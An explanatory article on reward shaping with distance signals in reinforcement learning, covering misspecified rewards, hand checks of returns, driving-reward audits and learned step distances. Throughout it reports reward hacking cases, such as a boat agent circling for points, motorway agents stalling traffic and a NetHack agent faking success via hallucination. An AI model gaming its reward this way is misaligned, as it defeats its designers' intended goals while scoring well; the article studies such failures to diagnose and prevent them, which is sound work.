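# Reward shaping with distance signals to correct misspecified objectives in reinforcement learning

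## Rewards, shaping terms and misspecified objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon, steer robots and train language models. In each case, somebody first had to express what the agent was supposed to achieve as a rule for assigning rewards.

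The reward rule is often flawed. It may be correct but give the agent too little to learn from, or it may reward the wrong behavior. A common response to both problems is reward shaping, which adds a second reward during training. Very often this second reward measures a distance, such as how far a robot is from its charger or how far a language model has drifted from an earlier version of itself. Adding a distance signal can speed up learning. Whether it can also correct a bad objective depends on its form and weight, both of which are easy to get wrong.

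### States, actions, policies and returns

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. Each action brings a reward and leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent starts out knowing almost nothing, and it learns what its actions do, and what those effects are worth, only by performing them (Laud, 2004, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the best choice, so how the agent got there makes no difference.

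The agent's target is the return, the sum of all the rewards in an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for the tenth action adds only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best policy is the one with the highest return, averaged over random outcomes. It is best only for a particular reward and γ, and a human observer might not approve of it.

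Delayed rewards cause much of the practical difficulty. Suppose a backgammon program receives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. After a win, it has to judge dozens of moves from that single number, though some were good and others were blunders that happened not to matter. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Laud points out that as the delay between a decision and its reward grows, the number of positions that might have mattered can grow exponentially, and the experience needed for a reliable estimate grows with it.

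### Two ways for a reward to fail

The backgammon reward is sparse, meaning that it comes so rarely that an agent seldom encounters it by chance. But it is correctly specified, because it rewards winning, which is what the programmer wants. Given enough games, an agent that maximises this reward will do what the programmer hoped.

A misspecified reward has a different fault, a mismatch between the intended reward and the proxy reward. The intended reward expresses what the designer wants, including in situations the designer did not foresee, and is rarely known in full. The proxy reward is the one the designer wrote. A proxy is misspecified when its best policy does worse on the intended reward than some other achievable policy would. A proxy can therefore assign strange values to many events and still be serviceable, provided its best policy does as well on the intended reward as any achievable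 policy.

Both faults can be present in one task, and surveys of the field tend to list them together. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that practical rewards may be sparse, delayed, coarse (one reward for a whole sequence of decisions) or imperfect proxies. The first three faults give the agent too little information, and only the last misdirects it. More training makes that last fault worse, because a better optimiser gets closer to the unintended policy that the proxy rewards.

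The best-known case is an OpenAI agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, assumed that the score would track the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

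The agent had successfully learned to maximise the reward it received. This is reward hacking, which means scoring high on the proxy reward while failing on the intended one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such cases from DeepMind, gives another example that involves a distance. The designers of a Lego-stacking task wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weak algorithm may never find such a loophole and may instead learn something close to the intended behaviour, so a slightly wrong reward can look fine until someone improves the algorithm.

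The two accounts of the boat disagree about the role of the targets. OpenAI presents them as the game's own scoring system, which its researchers adopted as the objective. Krakovna and colleagues present them as a shaping reward, an extra incentive towards finishing the race, and blame poor shaping for the result. OpenAI's account is first-hand, so it is the safer one to follow on the facts. The agent would have circled under either description, because it received the same single stream of numbers. The distinction matters to the designer, who has to decide which part of the reward to keep and which to repair.

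*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy that raises the return on the proxy ever lowers the return on the true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random with any probabilities), two rewards can satisfy this condition only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. The condition is stricter than a useful proxy needs to meet, because it covers every possible change of policy, including changes between two poor policies that no sensible training run would end on. A proxy can fail it even when the policy that maximizes the proxy does very well on the true reward. The paper also shows that useful unhackable pairs always exist over a finite set of policies.

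### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner first tried shaping by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, where he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball with its beak. The term first appeared in print in 1951, in his article "How to Teach Animals". Papers on reinforcement learning usually use a rat as the example. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, dates the idea at least to Skinner's work of 1938 and describes him rewarding any movement towards a lever until the rat pressed it. But according to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the apparatus delivered all the rewards in those early rat experiments, and Skinner admitted decades later that he had never shaped lever pressing by hand, though he had been sure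 it could be done.

The following year a magazine challenged Skinner to prove his claims on a dog. He fixed horizontal stripes to a wall, rewarded the dog whenever its head rose above a given stripe, and then moved to a higher one. Within twenty minutes the dog was running up the wall. The stripes were a crude measure of distance to the goal. Once the dog could reach one stripe, Skinner stopped rewarding it for reaching that height, a step that many later programs omit. A fixed shaping term doesn't raise the threshold as Skinner did, so the agent keeps receiving reward for the same easy move however often it repeats it.

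Like Skinner, roboticists in the 1990s took up shaping because waiting for the complete behaviour to appear by accident takes too long. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots. The robots learned to follow lights, to run home at a noise and to look for a light behind an obstacle. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their later book, Shalizi explains that a separate piece of code judged the robot's behaviour and delivered a constant stream of rewards and punishments. He regretted the need for this, since small local nudges may or may not add up to the right behaviour overall.

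Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, used a reward still closer to a distance signal. Her four wheeled robots had to learn to forage for pucks and carry them home. She rewarded delivery and added "progress estimators", functions that gave a positive or negative reward according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. She argued that these made the robots less sensitive to occasional errors in a noisy world and less likely to be rewarded for unsuitable behaviour that reached the goal by luck.

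All these schemes share one form. Write R for the reward that the task already has and F for the addition. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, it receives

R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′).

F is the shaping term, and it is called a distance term when the designer computes it from a distance. The learning algorithm needs no change because the agent receives the sum of R and F as its reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this addition from related techniques that replace R with a learned reward, or that keep R and act on the policy directly. The distinction matters because the mathematical guarantees for shaping apply to the additive form, so a method that replaces R needs its own guarantees.

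### Six cells in a row

A toy example small enough to work out by hand illustrates the issue. Six cells, numbered 0 to 5, lie in a row. The agent starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Its designer wants it to reach cell 5 and has written the following reward.

| Event | Reward | Does the episode end? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering cell 0 | −1 | yes |
| Entering cell 2 | 1, every time | no |
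| Reaching cell 5 | 3 | yes |
| Any other move | 0 | no |

The discount factor is 0.9. The designer may have added the reward at cell 2 to encourage the agent, because the cell lies on the way to the goal.

Walking straight to cell 5 takes four moves. The first enters cell 2 and earns 1, the next two earn nothing, and the fourth earns 3, discounted three times. The return is 1 + 0.9³ × 3 = 3.187. The agent can instead step into cell 2, out again, and back in, forever. This earns 1 on every second move, for a return of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.263, so the best policy never reaches cell 5.

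Looping for a while and then heading for the goal is also worse than looping forever, because each further lap raises the return. An agent that makes one extra visit to cell 2 before heading for the goal gets 1 + 0.81 × 3.187 = 3.581. Two extra visits bring 3.901, and ten bring 5.011. Even an agent placed in cell 4, next to the goal, does better by turning back, because returning to the loop is worth 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737, while stepping into cell 5 is worth 3.

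This is a small version of the CoastRunners lagoon, and the problem is misspecification rather than sparseness. Without the reward at cell 2, the reward function would have been sparse but correct. An agent moving at random from cell 1 would then reach cell 5 before cell 0 in one episode out of five, which is often enough to learn from. If the row had 1,001 cells, the chance of reaching the far end first would fall to one in a thousand. The agent would then need help learning, but its best policy would still be to walk to the far end.

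The failure depends on the discount factor γ as well as the rewards. With γ = 0.6 and the same rewards, the direct walk returns 1.648 and the endless loop 1.563, so the best policy goes to the goal. A designer who tested the rewards at that setting and later raised γ to make the agent more far-sighted would introduce the failure without changing the rewards.

Suppose the designer adds a distance term F to the reward R in the row, computed from the number of cells between the agent and cell 5. F could serve either of two purposes. The first is to speed up learning when R already has the right best policy, by helping the agent find that policy sooner. Most of the literature uses shaping for this purpose. Laud counts shaping as successful when the new problem is easier to learn and keeps the old best policy. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) also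 treats shaping, including shaping by distance to a goal, as a way to make learning more efficient. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of F that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The second job is to change what the agent learns. Here R has the wrong best policy, and F has to put a different one in its place, so the designer has to give up any guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. Shaping without that guarantee can go wrong. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports that a simulated bicycle rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles. The usual evaluation fails as well. Bahrpeyma describes the standard arrangement as training on R + F and judging the result on R, but in the six-cell row a successful repair would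 lower the score on R from 5.263 to 3.187. The designer has to judge the distance term by the intended reward instead, and nobody has written that reward down in full.

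## Finding out whether the reward is wrong or only hard to learn from

Before adding a distance term, a designer has to know which fault it is meant to correct. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) names misaligned behaviour and inefficient learning as separate results of a badly specified reward. The two can look the same because the agent fails at the task in both cases. The designer can tell them apart without having the whole intended reward, as long as they can say which of two particular behaviours is better.

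### Scoring a few behaviours by hand

The test has four steps.

1. Write down the outcome wanted, without mentioning the reward. For the row of six cells this might be "the agent reaches cell 5, and sooner is better".
2. Describe a few complete behaviours, including the best one the designer can think of and several bad ones. Doing nothing and endlessly repeating any event that pays are good candidates for the bad ones.
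3. Work out the return of each behaviour, using the discount factor that training will use.
4. Compare the returns. If a bad behaviour scores higher than the good one, the reward is wrong and more training will not help. If the good behaviour scores highest but the agent never finds it, the reward is only sparse.

The table applies the test to the six-cell row, starting from cell 1 with γ = 0.9. It lists the behaviours from the designer's most preferred to least preferred and gives their returns with and without the reward of 1 for entering cell 2.

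| Behaviour | Return with the reward at cell 2 | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to cell 5 | 3.187 | 2.187 |
| Go back once to revisit cell 2, then walk to cell 5 | 3.581 | 1.771 |
| Shuttle between cells 1 and 2 forever | 5.263 | 0 |
| Step into cell 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the reward at cell 2, shuttling endlessly earns the highest return, so the reward is wrong. Without that reward, the returns rank the behaviors in the order the designer intended. The agent then only needs to find cell 5 often enough to learn from it, and how often it does depends on the length of the row.

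A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because the list contains only the loopholes the designer thought of. In CoastRunners, OpenAI's researchers would have had to imagine the boat circling in the lagoon before they could score that behaviour. A failure can also mislead if the designer's example of good behaviour is clumsy. A bad behaviour might outscore that example even though a better example of good behaviour, missing from the list, would outscore both. The faulty reward would pass if the designer ran the test with a discount factor of γ = 0.6.

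Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They count a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's preference order, even if its only error is to rank two bad behaviours the wrong way round. Such an error can matter when training stops short of the best policy, as it usually does.

The last step of the test needs evidence from training, and a program can gather some of it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a shaped reward for a grid-world puzzle, and an agent trains on it in a trial run of 500 episodes. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 per cent suggests that the agent is collecting shaping reward without finishing the task. A mean reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10 per cent suggests that the signal is too weak.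 The language model then uses the diagnosis to revise its reward, up to three times.

DoorKey-8×8, one of the puzzles, is a clear example of a sparse reward. The agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, but the original function gives a reward only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on it succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.6 per cent with the revised rewards. The diagnosis accounts for only part of this gain, because a prompt that simply described the common failures recovered much of it. The first rule also raised false alarms on locomotion tasks, which give a reward at every step and have no yes-or-no measure of success.

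### Eight checks, tried on self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions, most of which need no learning algorithm. They applied the checks to rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of those rewards closely, usually with help from their designers. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

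The first check is for unsafe reward shaping, where "unsafe" refers to learning, not road safety. A driving reward should measure outcomes, such as arriving or crashing. A term that rewards a particular way of driving is shaping, so the designer needs either to use a form proven safe, such as the one Ng, Harada and Russell found, or to argue persuasively that the term does no harm.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Two more arguably did, and four did not. Some of the 13 rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, not steering straight, or having its turn signal on. Most of these are reasonable rules of thumb, but they are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

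The researchers studied eight of the 13 shaped rewards closely. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two, about a racing game, reported that the car did not take the best line because its reward encouraged it to stay in the centre of the track. The count of 13 rests on judgement because the papers did not say which terms were meant as hints. It also covers research published up to 2020, not the cars now on the road. Still, a designer who has not separated the goal from the hints has skipped the first step of the test above and has nothing to check the reward against.

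The second check compares the reward with human rankings of trajectories, where a trajectory is the record of one complete run. Knox and colleagues chose two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the trajectory with the crash a higher return.

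The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is an example of how this happens. It gives 1 for every metre of progress along the route. Knox and colleagues estimated that on a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway receives 500 for progress and 3 for the speed it has gained. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the total destruction of the vehicle. Its return is about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car. The progress term is a distance term, and at this weight it far outweighs all the others.

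A distance term can also misrank behaviours for reasons other than its weight. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it covers, so that a complete trip gives a total reward of 1. A taxi that always drops its passenger halfway would then receive the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest, although the researchers would much rather use the second taxi.

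### Reading risk tolerance from a reward

Two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below staying parked. The third check asks how large a risk of crashing such a reward tolerates. It uses three trajectories, a successful trip, a parked car and a crash, and finds the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

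This success rate p is called the indifference point. When the car's real success rate is above p, driving yields more reward on average than staying parked. One of the two rewards, which Isele and colleagues wrote in 2018 for crossing intersections, gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second limit.

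| Trajectory | Charge for time | Final event | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 20 steps, −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway across | 10 steps, −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked until time runs out | 100 steps, −1 | none | −1 |

Putting these returns into the equation gives −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked even for a car that crashes on 16 per cent of its crossings. At the indifference point, the car completes about five crossings of about 20 metres each for every crash, which comes to one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

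A designer can also use the same equation to calculate the collision penalty, C, that a tolerable risk requires: C = (1 + 0.8p)/(1 − p) − 0.1. For the reward to favour driving only when at least 9,999 crossings in 10,000 succeed, the penalty would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine driving rewards with human accident statistics. None required driving as safe as that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest favoured driving at about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for those teenagers. The figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the rewards was for a video game, but no plausible change to the assumptions would close the gap. The comparison also uses undiscounted returns, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. Leaving out discounting is reasonable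 when judging whether a reward describes good driving, but the designer has to include it to predict what the agent will learn.

One practical argument for a small collision penalty is that an agent that still drives badly may respond to a large one by never moving, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the true reward still reflects the right risk tolerance, and any leniency is explicitly a temporary aid to learning.

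### Loopholes and warning signs

The fourth check, for learnable loopholes, comes after some training. When an agent repeatedly does something undesirable, the designer takes a recorded trajectory, edits out the bad behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and compares the two returns. If the original scores higher, the reward is probably encouraging the behaviour. In the six-cell row, editing out each extra visit to cell 2 lowers the return, so the agent is circling because circling increases its return. If each cut had raised the return instead, unfinished learning would have been the more likely explanation.

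Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect the designers had already removed them by adjusting the reward through trial and error until the agent behaved well. That practice is one of the four warning signs, because a reward tuned to one algorithm and one length of training may fail when either changes.

The other warning signs are omissions from the reward, double counting and an incomplete description of the problem. A reward that leaves out something people care about, such as passenger comfort, gives it no value. A reward can also count one thing twice, for example by penalizing both collisions and repairs. Only one of the ten closely studied papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Without those details, nobody else can calculate the returns that the second and third checks require.

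### Why a good result with a weak agent proves little

Many designers skip these calculations, train an agent and look at what it does. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of reward hacking, Pan and colleagues tested how far such observations can be trusted. They built four environments, covering traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and an Atari game. Each had a true reward and at least one faulty proxy, with nine proxies in total. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training length, action precision and observation noise.

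The proxies had three kinds of fault, all of which occur in the traffic environment. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance, for instance by penalising harsh acceleration too lightly. A proxy with an ontological fault measures the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. A proxy with a scope fault measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as speed near one junction instead of along the whole road.

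More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. This happened with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was average speed. Small models learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road. This kept the motorway traffic fast and blocked the cars behind them, so average speed and average commuting time both rose.

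Pan and colleagues also saw reward hacking where proxy and true reward were positively correlated, so a good correlation among the policies tried so far does not rule out a misspecified reward. A smooth trend does not rule it out either, because the true reward can drop abruptly. A hand calculation avoids this weakness because a car parked on the slip road earns the same return whether or not any agent has learned to park there, but the designer has to think of that case.

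### When success scores highest and failure still spreads

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that the four-step test would miss. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17 per cent of attempts and a wrong one in 14 per cent. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, so the good behaviour did score highest. Training with these rewards raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points, with no statistically significant change in the wrong-drawer rate.

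The explanation lies in the remaining attempts, most of which achieved little. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, which puts these other failures at about 0.18. Training moved the robot away from them and towards anything that scored better, including the wrong drawer. For training that penalises departures from the starting policy, Luo and colleagues give a formula for the result. The new frequency of each attempt is proportional to

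old frequency × e^(r/β),

where r is the attempt's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 1 and, for simplicity, give every attempt the average score of its type. Successes then rise from 17 to 23 per cent and wrong-drawer attempts from 14 to 18, while the other failures fall from 69 to 58. When the training pressure is weak, an outcome spreads whenever its average score exceeds the average of the outcomes it can replace. It doesn't have to outscore success.

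Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check to run before training. The designer records the starting policy's own attempts, labels them, scores them with the proposed reward, and compares the average score for each bad outcome with the average score for whatever it competes against. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in only one of three arrangements. Its rate of wrong stacks went from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and to zero in the other two.

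The check needs between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and it uses bad behaviours that the agent produces instead of ones the designer imagines. It cannot score a behaviour that the starting policy never produces. A designer who can run both tests should do so, because a hand-made list can include the lagoon or the slip road before any agent has found it.

### A faulty reward or a faulty environment

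An agent can cheat even when its reward is sound. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them directly from the researchers involved. It separates agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that exploit a gap in the environment, such as a bug or a missing wall. A flawed reward generally has to be replaced, while a flawed environment needs a bug fix or an explicit rule. The accounts show that these failures vary widely, but anecdotes cannot show how common they are.

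A benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II produced one case of a wrong reward and one of a reward that was only hard to learn from. In the first case, its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. Some enemies can regenerate their shields, so the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing the enemies. The reward was wrong, and a hand calculation would have shown this, since endless damage yields more reward than a quick victory.

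In other experiments on the same benchmark, without reward shaping, the rewards rose as the researchers hoped. But the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units, where the game's competent built-in AI took over and fought for them. Winning the battle was the outcome the designers wanted, so a ranking by outcome alone would not have revealed the problem. The designers had never stated that the agents must do the fighting. They fixed the environment by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

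The division is not always clear-cut. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. To fix this, the researchers enclosed the playing area and added a distance term that penalised agents according to how far outside it they went.

Whidden tried to train an agent to play the game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent whenever the screen differed by more than a set threshold from every screen it had already seen. The agent stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing "new" screens. The environment was working as intended, but the animations counted as progress under the distance measure. Raising the threshold solved the problem.

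Replacing a sparse reward can introduce misspecification, as in the dungeon game NetHack. Agents win so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game score instead. The score gives more frequent feedback, but agents can raise it without getting closer to winning. In a 2021 competition, many agents whose designers had made this switch scored highly by staying near the entrance and killing monsters.

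A later NetHack agent had the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down, but it learned to get credit for this without leaving the first level. It ate a mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters appear to change shape at random, and the software recorded a success when a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The agent's recorded success rate was 40 per cent, which was unprecedented because earlier algorithms had never found the trick. To stop it, a bonus for going deeper would have had to outweigh the reward for the task itself, whereas a success test that ignored hallucinations would have made the trick impossible.

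## Choosing how to measure distance to the goal

A designer who adds a distance term has to choose what the distance will measure. Two places that are close on a map can be far apart for an agent that has to walk between them. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | What it needs | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Coordinates of the agent and the goal | Where an obstacle blocks the direct path |
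| Manhattan distance (cells across plus cells up or down) | The same, on a grid without diagonal moves | Where an obstacle blocks the direct path |
| Steps along the shortest path | A complete map of which moves lead where | Where some steps do more harm than others |
| Step distance learned from experience | Recorded runs that cover the relevant states | Where the recordings are thin or the agent took detours |
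| Distance judged from images or language | A goal description and a pretrained model | Where a state looks closer to the goal than it is |

### A wall between the agent and the goal

Suppose an agent on a grid stands two cells to the left of its goal, with a wall in between. The only way around the wall takes ten steps: four up, two across and four down. The next table gives the distance to the goal after each move. The figure in brackets is the reward for that move if the agent gains 1 for each unit the distance falls and loses 1 for each unit it rises.

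| Move | Straight-line | Manhattan | Steps along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 1, up | 2.24 (−0.24) | 3 (−1) | 9 (+1) |
| 2, up | 2.83 (−0.59) | 4 (−1) | 8 (+1) |
| 3, up | 3.61 (−0.78) | 5 (−1) | 7 (+1) |
| 4, up | 4.47 (−0.87) | 6 (−1) | 6 (+1) |
| 5, across | 4.12 (+0.35) | 5 (+1) | 5 (+1) |
| 6, across | 4 (+0.12) | 4 (+1) | 4 (+1) |
| 7, down | 3 (+1) | 3 (+1) | 3 (+1) |
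| 8, down | 2 (+1) | 2 (+1) | 2 (+1) |
| 9, down | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1) |
| 10, down | 0 (+1) | 0 (+1) | 0 (+1) |

With the straight-line and Manhattan distances, the agent's total reward does not rise above zero until the ninth move, so an agent that looks fewer than nine moves ahead does better by standing still. Step distance gives a reward of 1 for every move along the route, so the agent does not need to look ahead.

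The harm done by a poor distance measure depends on how the reward uses it. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the Manhattan distance, with γ = 0.9. Standing by the wall forever returns −20 and walking round it returns −23.6, so the best policy is never to leave. If the reward is minus the step distance instead, walking round the wall is better, because it returns −34.9 while standing still returns −100.

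Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem in a simulated world of up to 20 blocks. Their agent read an instruction, viewed the board from above and pushed one block at a time. A distance term rewarded it for reducing the straight-line distance between the blocks and their target positions. Other blocks sometimes stood in the way, so they added a second term that rewarded the agent for copying moves from a demonstration.

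With both terms, the agent's average error was 3.60 block widths. The error rose to 4.33 without the distance term, but only to 3.74 without the demonstration term. Straight-line distance was evidently useful on most instructions, even though it misled the agent on some. But when the researchers used negative distance as the whole reward, learning failed to converge and the error was 8.36, worse than the 5.95 of an agent that never moved anything.

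A standard shortest-path algorithm can calculate the step distance exactly when a complete map is available. A robot with continuous joint angles, or an agent that sees only images, has no list of states to run the algorithm on, so it must estimate the distance from experience.

### Learning the number of steps from recorded runs

The minimum action distance from one state to another is the smallest number of actions that can take the agent there. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it from recordings of an agent's behaviour, without using rewards. If a run passes through one state and reaches another 14 steps later, the minimum distance from the first to the second is at most 14. Only consecutive states in a run give an exact distance. They are either the same state or one action apart, as *Asymmetric Norms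 to Approximate the Minimum Action Distance* (2023) points out.

Steccanella and Jonsson's neural network turns each state into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding. The estimated distance d between two states is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. For two states that occur n steps apart in a run, training minimises

((d − n)/n)² + (max(0, d − n)/n)².

The first part pulls d towards n. The second adds a penalty when d is larger than n, since n is an upper limit. Suppose one run gets from the start to the goal in 10 steps and another in 14. For this pair of states alone, the loss is smallest at d = 10.8. Without the second part it would be smallest at 11.4, so the penalty brings the estimate closer to the true minimum, but not all the way to it.

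The researchers used the learned distance as a potential, in the form that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the optimal policy unchanged. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, their agent learned faster and earned more reward than the same agent without the distance term. On three other standard control tasks, the term made no difference because the goal they chose did not match the task.

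Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, also argue for counting actions, because a straight-line distance can trap an agent behind a wall. (A method called Sibling Rivalry keeps the spatial distance and treats such traps as places to avoid.) Their estimate comes from a network that predicts reward. An agent moving at random first collects 10,000 moves in a grid world with two rooms. If a reward r arrives m steps after a state, that state gets the label γᵐr, with γ = 0.99. The network's prediction f is trained to minimise

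(γᵐr − f)².

For a reward of 1, a state 10 steps before the goal has the label 0.90 and a state 60 steps before it has 0.55, so a higher prediction means fewer steps to the goal. The shaping term rewards the agent for moving to states with higher predictions. Its weight falls steadily to zero over a set number of episodes, so errors in the predictor matter less as training goes on.

Hlynsson and Wiskott compared this predictor with one that learned only from the raw reward at the goal. In their largest test, with four rooms and random starting points and goals, shaping with the raw predictor gave the shortest episodes for both learning algorithms they tried. In the simpler two-room world, the same shaping hindered one of the algorithms. These results weakly support learned distance, because the raw predictor worked more like a goal detector, rewarding the agent when the goal came into view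 and giving little guidance before that.

The labels also count the steps a random agent happened to take, which may be many more than necessary. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the same limitation in contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish states that follow one another in a run from unrelated states. The learned distance reflects the path the recorded agent took rather than the shortest one.

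### When going and returning cost different amounts

If the wall had a one-way door that opened only from the goal's side, reaching the goal would still take ten steps, but coming back would take two. Steccanella and Jonsson's embedding gives both trips the same distance and is trained to match the smaller step count. Along the route round the wall, that count goes 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, which is the same as the Manhattan distance. The learned distance would therefore mislead the agent in the same way.

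A directed distance, called a quasimetric in mathematics, avoids this by letting the distance from a to b differ from the distance from b to a. It is never negative, it is zero from any state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so going through a third state never shortens the trip.

Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), a 2023 method, learns such a distance by maximizing the average distance between states while keeping d at no more than 1 for every recorded move. If we ignore the direction of moves, we can picture the states as beads, with a string of length 1 for each recorded move. Pulling two beads apart tightens the shortest chain of strings between them, and the length of that chain is the number of steps between the two states.

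Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, also use the number of steps between states further apart in a run. Their method, MadDist, minimises the sum of three averages:

- (d/n − 1)², for two states n steps apart in a run, which pulls the estimate towards the recorded number of steps
- w₁ × max(0, 1 − d/D)², for two states picked at random, which pushes them apart until they are at least a chosen distance D from each other
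- w₂ × max(0, d − n)², for states a limited number of steps apart in a run, which penalises estimates above the recorded number.

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the second and third parts. MadDist makes the distance directed by counting only the positive differences between the two states' embeddings, so swapping the states can change the result.

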